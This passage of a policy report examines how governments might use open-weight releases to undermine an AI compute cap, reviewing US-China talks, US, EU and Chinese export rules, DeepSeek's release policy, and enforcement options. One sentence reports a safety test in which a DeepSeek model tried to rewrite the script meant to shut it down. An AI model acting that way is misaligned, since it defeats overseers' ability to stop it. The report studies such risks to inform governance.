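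*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The state-run newspaper Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers who made similar points. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow it down with restrictions on chips and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. These critics were responding to an unequal bargain, so we can't tell from their replies how China would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

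The most alarming Chinese text appeared in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might produce systems that have different goals from ours and threaten human survival. The essay acknowledges that openness has drawbacks, citing criminals who used open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries during 2026.

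The essay's remedies are much milder than its diagnosis. It calls for safety red lines, monitoring and emergency systems, and proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and public health. It says unilateral export controls have damaged trust, and lists open-source technology sharing among the areas where cooperation has stalled. It also recommends giving developing countries more computing power. This could fit with a training cap if they used the chips mainly for inference, but the essay proposes no cap. Eleven days later, the journal's website republished the diagnosis without the remedies as 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

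An essay in Qiushi shows what the Party is willing to have its members read. That makes it a better guide to official thinking than a professor's article, but it is far from a negotiating position. The essay also makes it harder for the Party to claim ignorance, because members who read it now know that advanced AI might escape control and that open models can spread harm.

Some senior advisers don't want any limit on progress. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "because of one concern or another" and preferred rules that make systems trustworthy. Taken literally, that position would rule out a compute cap. A government that shared it would reject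 the cap in negotiations and would not need to undermine it by releasing models.

### The Trump-Xi talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, they talked about guardrails but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Loke and Casper cite American press reports that the agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, although neither government confirmed this. If the reports were right, officials in both countries already considered open models a subject for negotiation. The stated concern was misuse by criminals and terrorists, which is a different problem from a government releasing models to escape a cap.

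Before the second summit, in Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The leaders then agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's account, as described in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), added that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

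Trump's public position was much less cooperative. On the morning of the summit, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed China felt the same. Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg points out that this position doesn't fit well with the notification system Trump's Treasury Secretary was proposing.

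The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The same day, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

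The United States had also tightened its chip controls days before that meeting. According to Rhodium Group, the new rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the United States wanted to talk about safety while limiting only China's computing power. That would make them less willing to give up open releases, one of their few ways to offset the restrictions.

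Incident reports and a shared wish for human control fall far short of a limit on training. At the end of 2026, neither government faced a cap it needed to defeat, and the American president had publicly rejected much weaker rules. So neither state had probably backed open releases to sabotage a cap up to that point. Their behavior up to then is poor evidence of what they would do if a cap became likely, because their incentives would change.

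### What would show intent

The clearest evidence would be a document, such as an order telling companies to publish their models by a date taken from the negotiating schedule. Outsiders would probably see such a document only through a leak or a defector, so they would have to rely mostly on behaviour.

A government would reveal a good deal about its motives if it overruled a company's plan to keep a model closed. If officials made Alibaba publish a model it had planned to sell, or paid it for the lost revenue, commercial motives could no longer explain the release. American officials could do something similar with a large contract that required a closed developer to publish its best weights shortly before a cut-off date. In both cases the government might still be seeking influence rather than trying to weaken a cap, so the timing and any official explanation would matter too.

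The timing of releases alone would prove little about a state's motives. Chinese companies already publish strong models every few months, so some would come out just before a cut-off date by chance. Companies would also have a commercial reason to hurry, since a model trained before the limit would face weaker competition afterwards. Kimi K3, for example, was announced on the day of the WAICO signing, which could have been deliberate or a coincidence. A sudden rise in releases after talks became serious would be stronger evidence, especially if it included companies that normally kept their best models closed.

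The contents of a release could also reveal its purpose. A company that wants customers benefits from keeping some commercial rights and selling access to the largest version. Someone trying to defeat a cap would want the model to be as useful as possible without large data centres. They would add small versions that run on a few chips, the raw base model for others to train, and tools that reduce the compute needed for further training, all under a licence without conditions. Many ordinary open releases include some of these, so a release would be suspicious only if it included all of them and the company had never done that before.

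A government's behavior in negotiations would be a better test of its intent. If it accepted a strict limit on training but refused even to discuss the publication of weights, it would invite suspicion, particularly if it was encouraging releases at the same time. A government using releases as leverage would say what it wanted in return, for example by offering to delay the next model if the United States sold it more chips. One that restricted its own releases as the talks advanced would probably not be trying to defeat the cap. Even such restrictions could mislead, since Arcesati notes that the limits China is reportedly considering may reflect a fear of losing know-how more than a fear of dangerous AI.

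Loke and Casper's proposal for a joint technical working group on open-weight models offers an inexpensive way to learn more about a state's intentions. The group could later develop shared standards for the riskiest models. Researchers anywhere can test public weights without relying on the other government's word, so the two sides would need less trust than they would for closed models. A state that supports open releases for commercial reasons would lose little by agreeing to test its most capable models before publication and withhold the few that proved dangerous. A state that meant to defeat a cap would be much more reluctant to agree, because it would most want to publish those few models.

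## How existing laws and export controls treat open weights

The United States, the European Union and China have each written rules that combine a compute threshold with a provision on published weights. In June 2026 the US government also cut off foreign access to two closed models. None of these measures caps the compute a developer may use for training, but they are the best evidence of how governments treat open releases when they have some legal means of stopping them.

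| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Applies to | Closed weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rescinded | 10²⁶ FLOP or more | Licence to send them abroad | Exempt |
| US order, June 2026 | Over after nearly three weeks | Two named Anthropic models | No foreign access | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | In force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing and risk reduction | Same duties |
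| China's Announcement No. 48, October 2026 | Draft, with registration already compulsory | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion weights or a global top-ten place | Licence to transfer them abroad | Near-automatic licence before release, no control afterwards |

### Two American controls on closed models

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule in its last days in office. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also extended American export controls to model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send many countries the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the controls would also have covered weights that foreign companies produced with American chips, wherever those companies were based.

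Anyone could still publish weights without a licence. According to Caixin Global, officials thought the economic and social benefits of advanced open models outweighed the threats. The exemption made little difference at the time because, as a second Caixin Global explainer pointed out, open models fell below the compute threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of that.

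The exemption also followed an older principle that American export law generally does not restrict published information, whatever the technology, because export licences are issued for named recipients and anyone may read a publication.

For a developer above the threshold, the exemption made it legally simpler to publish a model worldwide than to send it to one foreign customer. Few companies would have published a model just to avoid the paperwork, since they would have lost the income from selling access. The exemption would have been more useful to a government that wanted to spread a model abroad.

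The rule also seems to have exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since guarding a set of weights achieves little if anyone can download better ones. But each record-breaking open release trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would then have raised the threshold for control, so a foreign developer could have loosened American export controls by publishing a model. The exemption was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying.

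Thirteen months later, the same administration applied export controls to closed models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). A Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 22 June listed the ban among the week's news for local exporters. According to MacCarthy, the controls forced both models offline for nearly three weeks, which would mean they returned around the beginning of July. The controls did not stop Anthropic from releasing stronger versions in the autumn.

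The order worked because both models were closed. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 at launch, the order would have come three days too late. Officials can stop an open release only before it happens, so they need to know that it is coming and roughly what the model can do. British and American testers finished their first assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot published the weights, but they had no power over the release.

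### The EU's threshold and its open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold than the Diffusion rule and is stricter with powerful open models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft has little purpose if the developer intends to release the weights, but the other duties make sense for an open model.

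The EU AI Act exempts developers of smaller open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Act therefore applies lighter rules to open models only while they are fairly weak, whereas the US AI Diffusion rule exempted published weights of any strength.

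DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is well above it, and Kimi K3 probably is too. Even if K3 were below the threshold, it would have trouble qualifying for the exemption, because the Commission's guidelines accept only licences that let people use, change and share a model freely, and K3's licence restricts large hosting businesses.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of larger models. This power would be useful for a small model distilled from a much stronger one, which a limit stated only in FLOP could miss. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold, whereas the original FRONTIER Act would have allowed American officials only to raise theirs.

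The Act mostly does not cover further training of public weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 33 times the post-training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 used between 5% and 8% as much compute as V3's original training, so someone who repeated it on V3's public weights would be far below the one-third threshold.

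The Act doesn't require anyone to get permission before publishing. A developer assesses its own risks and decides whether to publish, and the Commission can intervene if it disagrees. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open model, that would help only if it acted before the release. It also has limited leverage over a Chinese developer that earns nothing in Europe and publishes on an American website.

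### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 are in AI and 17 are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment on the proposal, published as the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026).

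According to 荣智慧, writing in the magazine 南风窗 (2026), exporting a large model's core technology would require a licence if training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, if the model had at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world.

The three conditions can cover different models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which exceeds the size limit. But only 104 billion are active at a time, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A dense model with 1.9 trillion weights trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be within both numerical limits. 荣智慧 lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as the other Chinese models above 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it would meet the ranking condition because it is in the top ten.

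The ranking condition handles progress better than a fixed number because it can cover an efficient model trained with little compute. But it has a weakness as a limit on what AI can do, since older models drop out of the top ten without becoming any less capable when stronger ones appear. The commerce ministry also plans to remove outdated technologies from the list. These removals suit export controls, which are meant to protect a country's lead over others. The drafters of a compute cap would want a limit that stays in place as the technology advances, because the cap is meant to stop models from becoming too capable.

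The draft would also control some models because of their training data, whatever their size. It would prohibit exporting models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the information most important to national security, and require a licence to export models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

What happens to a model that needs a licence depends on how it travels. The commerce ministry's spokesperson went through the main cases on the day of the announcement:

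| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence possible |
| New open-weight release | Near-automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
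| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said companies could essentially release a model openly as soon as they had reported the release. 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise described restrictions on models above 2 trillion weights, but automatic licences for future open releases. ERNIE 5.0 gets neither form of relief because Baidu has kept it closed.

Like the Diffusion rule, the draft makes it easier to publish a model than to supply it privately. Suppose Alibaba wanted to install a restricted model on a Singapore bank's servers. It would need an ordinary licence, which officials might delay or refuse. If it published the weights instead, it would get a near-automatic licence, and the bank could download the model without any licence. A company that wanted to keep its weights secret would not do this, but one that already planned to publish would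 have no reason to worry about the controls.

The draft treats the two most dangerous capabilities on its list differently. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find security flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on Firefox, can plausibly do both. If officials classified a general-purpose model like this as malicious-code technology, Z.ai could not legally publish its next such model, because prohibited technologies can't be licensed. If they classified it as flaw-discovery technology, Z.ai could publish almost at once. Officials would have considerable discretion, because a general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly into a list of separate technologies.

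### Registration and the period since November

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies when a company sells a technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. Companies judge for themselves whether they need to register, and the announcement does not mention waiting for approval.

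Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The account did not name the models. It was trying to calm fears that China was about to close its AI industry to foreigners, so it had good reason to choose cases that had gone smoothly. Even so, the cases show that companies treat an open licence as a technology export and report it. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that registration did not give DeepSeek its first permission to operate abroad, since foreigners could already use its models.

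The registration form was plainly designed for ordinary sales, since it has fields for the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. An open release is available to anyone in any country, for any purpose, at no charge, so officials gain only a record of which company is about to publish which model. That record could become useful under a cap on training compute, because a government that had promised to delay certain releases would need to know about them in advance.

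The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final list is known to have appeared by 5 December, so the thresholds were still proposals while companies continued to register. Open releases also continued. On 4 December, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that Alibaba had published Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, far below the proposed size limit. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that Alibaba and Tencent had also recently said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make open releases safer.

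### How Beijing arrived at the draft

The draft is milder towards open models than the discussions that led to it. Officials began work on it in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June, led by the commerce ministry, on restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. RANE reported in July that officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. The talks covered models the companies had not yet released, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

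The only detailed scheme that summer was an unofficial proposal from a round table of legal scholars. It had three tiers, ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The top tier would have stopped the releases that most concern supporters of a cap. The ministries adopted registration as a temporary measure and proposed licences for restricted technologies, but they did not propose keeping models in China on the basis of capability alone.

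Companies seem to have influenced the result. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adjusted some of the AI entries since the first draft, and that the published version included many of the companies' suggestions. Neither lawyer said that the companies had asked for the near-automatic licences, but the companies would have had good reason to, since many of them use open releases to attract customers.

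The ministry gave safety as one reason for the controls. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI to attack critical systems, and said the aim was to keep AI under human control. But the background reported in 南风窗 is mostly about keeping Chinese technology under Chinese control. Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in summer 2025. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus abandoned the deal in August.

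Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), made a similar point, saying the list would help prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. China guards against a buyer who wants one company's technology, yet it lets companies give such technology to everyone. These positions are consistent if officials mainly fear losing control of companies and their engineers. With an open release, China gives up some exclusivity but keeps the developer, its staff and its next model at home. If that is their reasoning, officials gave less weight to what a public model might do than the safety language suggests.

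### DeepSeek's rules for its own releases

DeepSeek published stricter conditions for open releases than the government had proposed. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy, described in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it now intends to approve a model's open release separately from its launch on DeepSeek's website. A model could therefore be approved for the website but not for open release, or the reverse.

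The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. For each, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest existing open-weight models and with existing frontier models.

| Level in a given area | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
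| L2 | Level with that model or better, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, protective measures, tests without safeguards, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | No release unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin |

Judging each area separately is sensible, since a model can be average overall and still be unusually good at biology. Testing without safeguards is also sensible, because a company's filters run on its own servers and don't come with the downloaded weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites a November test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so in 12% of trials with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off.

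The levels shift whenever someone publishes a stronger open model. Suppose the best open model scores 150 for cyberattack ability and the frontier is at 170. A new model that scores 158 is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. Once DeepSeek publishes it, the best open score rises to 158, so a later model that scores 157 is at L1 and needs only a routine assessment. After a few such releases, a model that would have needed the committee's approval a year earlier could need only a routine assessment. Releases by other companies have the same effect, even if those companies have no safety policy.

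The policy similarly loosens as the best closed models improve. A model that scores 170 is at L3 today but would be at L2 once the best closed models reached 180. Only the red lines are meant to describe a fixed level of danger, and L1 models don't have to be checked against them. DeepSeek takes the red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but relies on expert judgement to decide how close a model is to crossing them.

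A compute cap would make the policy stricter. It would slow or stop the advance of the frontier, so open models would catch up with the best closed ones and more of DeepSeek's new models would reach L3. Without a cap, DeepSeek may seldom have to withhold a model. The open models that officials tested for cyberattack ability in 2026 were generally several months behind the frontier, which would have put the strongest of them at L2.

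DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's management and staff, though it can invite outside experts. The company promises to keep the people who test models independent of those who release them, but it does not promise to publish its full analysis of a risky model. It can also change the policy at any time. On 4 December, a day after the policy was published, 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. It is not clear whether the company withdrew the policy or only removed the page. The disappearance illustrates the risk for a government of relying on such a policy as part of an agreement.

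### Powers that governments have left unused

China and the United States can both stop developers from distributing a powerful model. The US Commerce Department took two models offline within days of a launch, and China has made companies register before they send a listed technology abroad. But when the two governments wrote general rules for model weights, both chose to allow open releases. The American rule exempted them, while under the Chinese draft developers would report them and then receive a licence quickly. The EU applies the same duties to powerful open and closed models, but developers don't need permission before releasing either kind.

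China could reverse its choice most easily. Under the draft, an open release of a restricted model would still need a licence, which officials have promised to grant quickly. To hold back a model, they would only have to remove open releases from the cases that qualify for automatic treatment. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. This interpretation fits the draft well, and it means China could offer to delay particular releases as part of a compute agreement and would have an office ready to carry out the promise.

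The United States would have more to change. It would need to make an exception to the long-standing principle that published information is exempt from export controls, and developers would probably challenge that exception in court as a restriction on speech. The EU would need to add an approval step to a law that has none. In all three places, a change would affect only future releases. Announcement No. 48 explicitly excludes technology that is already public, and a company that expected a stricter rule could still publish its best model before the rule took effect.

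## What an agreement could add

A public release is visible within hours but irreversible. A government could order a stop to further training on the released weights, but it would probably never learn that the training was happening. Negotiators will therefore get most from rules that apply before publication, because later rules can restrain only organisations big enough to find.

### Where detection fails

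In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become intractable as the threshold falls. Whatever the threshold, inspectors can cut the power to a data centre they control and track new chips from the handful of factories that make them. But smaller hidden facilities are harder to distinguish from the buildings around them.

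A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below. They think inspectors could not rule out even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner deliberately hid it.

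The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which three or four H100s could reach within a year. Satellites reliably reveal only clusters at least about 3,000 times that size. Sales records help locate chips, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a thorough search would still leave around a million AI chips unaccounted for, enough for some 60,000 clusters of 16. Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, but tracking works better for chips not yet made than for those already sold.

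### A ban on publishing weights

Under a publication ban, each government would forbid anyone in its territory from publishing the weights of a model above an agreed level. The ban would have to cover models trained before the cut-off date. Otherwise the owner of a strong closed model could publish it the day after the cap took effect, and the public would gain several months of progress at once.

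Companies could register their strongest models and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file. If a registered file appeared online, anyone could match it to its fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so inspectors would also need to compare the weights themselves. Identifying who released the model would be harder, since a state could leak it anonymously and blame hackers. An agreement could address this by holding each government responsible for any registered model that leaks from its territory, whoever took it. That would give governments a strong reason to improve security, although penalties could not reverse a leak.

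Compute alone would be a poor basis for the ban. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120B scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. A publication limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed gpt-oss-120B to be released. A better rule would require models trained above a fairly low compute threshold to be tested for dangerous abilities, and ban publication of any that failed. Models should be judged against a fixed level of danger, not by comparison with existing models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and DeepSeek adopted in its policy.

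A ban would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States, as nuclear secrecy law has. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech.

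Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. Scher and colleagues note that American export rules held back its private development and use until 1996. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because people can copy them instantly, and that governments should control hardware instead. The comparison is right about published weights, but producing a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, while a mathematician can reinvent a cipher with pen and paper. A model is therefore closer to a centrifuge before publication, and a ban at that stage has a reasonable chance of working.

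### A standstill during negotiations

A ban that takes effect with the treaty would not cover models published during the talks. Governments could agree at the outset to hold back new open releases above a certain capability until the talks ended. Each side could check the other's compliance by watching the main hosting sites.

A nine-month standstill on releases could have a large benefit. Closed developers have recently gained just over two points a month on Epoch AI's index. If open developers matched that pace, the standstill would leave publicly available models about 19 points lower on the cut-off date than they would otherwise be, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But companies would keep training during the standstill, and they could release everything they had saved up when it ended unless a publication ban followed immediately.

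Chinese developers would bear most of the burden, since many of them use open releases to win customers, while American companies could keep selling access to closed models. The American government might benefit from dragging out the talks. China would therefore want an expiry date and something in return, such as a promise of no new chip controls for the same period. China could use its proposed export licences to hold back releases. The United States has no comparable power over open weights, so its quickest option would be to seek a voluntary promise from the few American companies that publish strong models.

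A standstill could also set off the rush it was meant to prevent. If officials announced it a month ahead, companies would have a month to publish their model weights. It would have to start the day it was announced, and even then some companies might hear of it early.

### Counting cumulative compute

A rule on cumulative compute is meant to stop developers from building a banned model in small steps, but it could easily ban far too much.

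Suppose a university team wants to teach DeepSeek-R1 a language that has little text online. It fine-tunes the model on 20 million tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

If only new compute counts, the project uses less than a two-hundred-thousandth of a cap set at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original training counts too, the total is:

(4 × 10²⁴) + (4.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 4.000004 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is four times the cap, and almost none of it comes from the team's own training. R1 was over the limit before they started, so under this rule they could not legally train it at all. Nobody could teach it a language, fit it to a hospital's records or repair a safety flaw, though people could still run the unrepaired model.

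Counting each run separately has the opposite fault. A developer could put R1 through ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, keeping each below the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ but using nine times that limit in total. Inspectors would still have to approve each run. A third rule would add up only the training done on a model and its ancestors since the cut-off date.

| What counts | Limit | Language project | Ten successive runs |
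|---|---|---|---|
| Each new run separately | 10²³ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed with approval |
| All compute, including the original run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| All new compute since the cut-off date | 10²³ FLOP | Allowed | Banned from the second run |

Counting new compute since the cut-off date is the best of these rules, but it depends on honest records. A weights file doesn't record how much compute was used to produce it, and someone who downloads a modified model may not know how many people have already trained it. The receipts that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would help only with work done on new chips.

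The agreement could exempt any training run below, say, 10²¹ FLOP to spare small projects the paperwork. That would exempt the language project but not a run like DeepSeek's fine-tuning of V3's base model on 800,000 examples, which took at least 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Known companies could follow such a rule, but a secret group with 16 H100s would pass that threshold in under 18 hours, and inspectors would have almost no chance of noticing.

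Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, also complicates the compute count. If the student's total had to include the teacher's compute, a developer who trained on ordinary web pages might exceed the cap by accident, because many pages now contain text written by AI. A narrower rule could count the teacher's compute only when the developer deliberately collected the teacher's outputs. Inspectors could check this for approved runs, since the Scher draft gives them access to the training data.

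### Limits on large-scale inference

If simply running public models becomes dangerous, a limit on training is no longer enough. An agreement could also cap the computing power that one owner may use to run models above a certain capability, or require a licence for that use.

Like chip controls, such a limit could slow a government that wanted to run many copies for AI research, but it would not affect a criminal group that needed only a few. A large user could also spread the work across many small sites, because separate copies of a model don't need fast connections between them. The agreement would therefore have to limit each owner's total compute, not just the size of each cluster.

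Checking what the copies are doing is harder than counting them. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier for inspectors to tell whether chips are training a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous research. AI companies already watch for customers who try to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss. Scher and Thiergart suggest locking a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring that building closely, but this can't work for weights that are already public.

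Inference limits would also affect far more people than training limits, because hospitals, banks and ordinary users depend on inference. Inspectors who examined it closely could see those users' private data. Baker and colleagues describe ways to check a data centre's declared work without revealing confidential information, but many of those tools don't exist yet. An equal limit per owner would constrain American companies most because they own more chips, and China might welcome it for that reason. Negotiators would do better to keep inference limits in reserve, for use if tests show that a public model can greatly speed up AI research.

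### Duties on hosting sites

An agreement could require hosting sites to check large uploads for proof of approval, remove banned weights and keep records of who posted them. Inspectors could test compliance by searching the sites or trying to upload a banned file.

This would take a lot of work. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to CFG. Users have deliberately removed every safeguard from thousands of versions of advanced models on the site, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. A site could block exact copies automatically, but would need people or better software to judge altered ones. If the penalties were heavy, the site would probably delete harmless models to be safe.

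Removal would mostly hinder casual users, but that still has some value because they have few other ways to get a capable model. The United States and China could each regulate their own sites without waiting for a treaty. But Loke and Casper point out in The Wire China that 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies. An upload banned in one country could therefore spread from the other unless both used the same list of banned models.

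### Pressure on countries outside the agreement

One country outside the agreement could undo a publication ban, since a model published there would be available everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Other countries therefore matter less than China at first, but an agreement meant to last decades would need nearly all of them.

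Most of the available pressure on non-members works through chip controls like those in the Scher draft. That draft is the only one of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* that raises the option of stopping non-members from renting chips abroad. Such controls could keep a non-member from training a stronger model, but not from publishing one it already had or one stolen from a member.

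The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what pressure can achieve and where it fails. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew and built them despite sanctions. These few exceptions did not destroy the treaty, because a country with a bomb doesn't automatically give one to everybody else, whereas a country that publishes a model makes it available to everyone.

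Sanctions would be especially awkward to impose on a friendly country. According to CFG, the French company Mistral presents open models as part of France's technological independence. Washington and Beijing would both find it hard to cut France off from chips over a release that French law allowed. Offering members benefits such as shared computing power or cheap access to strong closed models would probably persuade more countries than threats would. The draft includes pooled resources for this purpose among the early steps towards a treaty.

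### The case against restricting release

Opponents of restrictions fear that a few companies and governments would control the best AI. A cap could make this worse. If new training stopped and publishing existing models became illegal, companies that already owned the strongest closed models would keep their lead for as long as the agreement lasted, and no new competitor would hold down prices. Baker and colleagues warn that inspections could also concentrate power, and recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

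Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good argument for stopping the race, but it doesn't address the complaint about models that already exist. An agreement could address that complaint by requiring the owners of the best closed models to sell access on equal terms to any lawful customer, including those in countries not on friendly terms with the owners' government.

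Independent researchers would also lose access. They can examine a public model's internals, test it without the developer's permission and publish the results. A developer that controls access can turn away its critics. Research programmes could replace some of this access, but only if someone other than the developer chose the participants.

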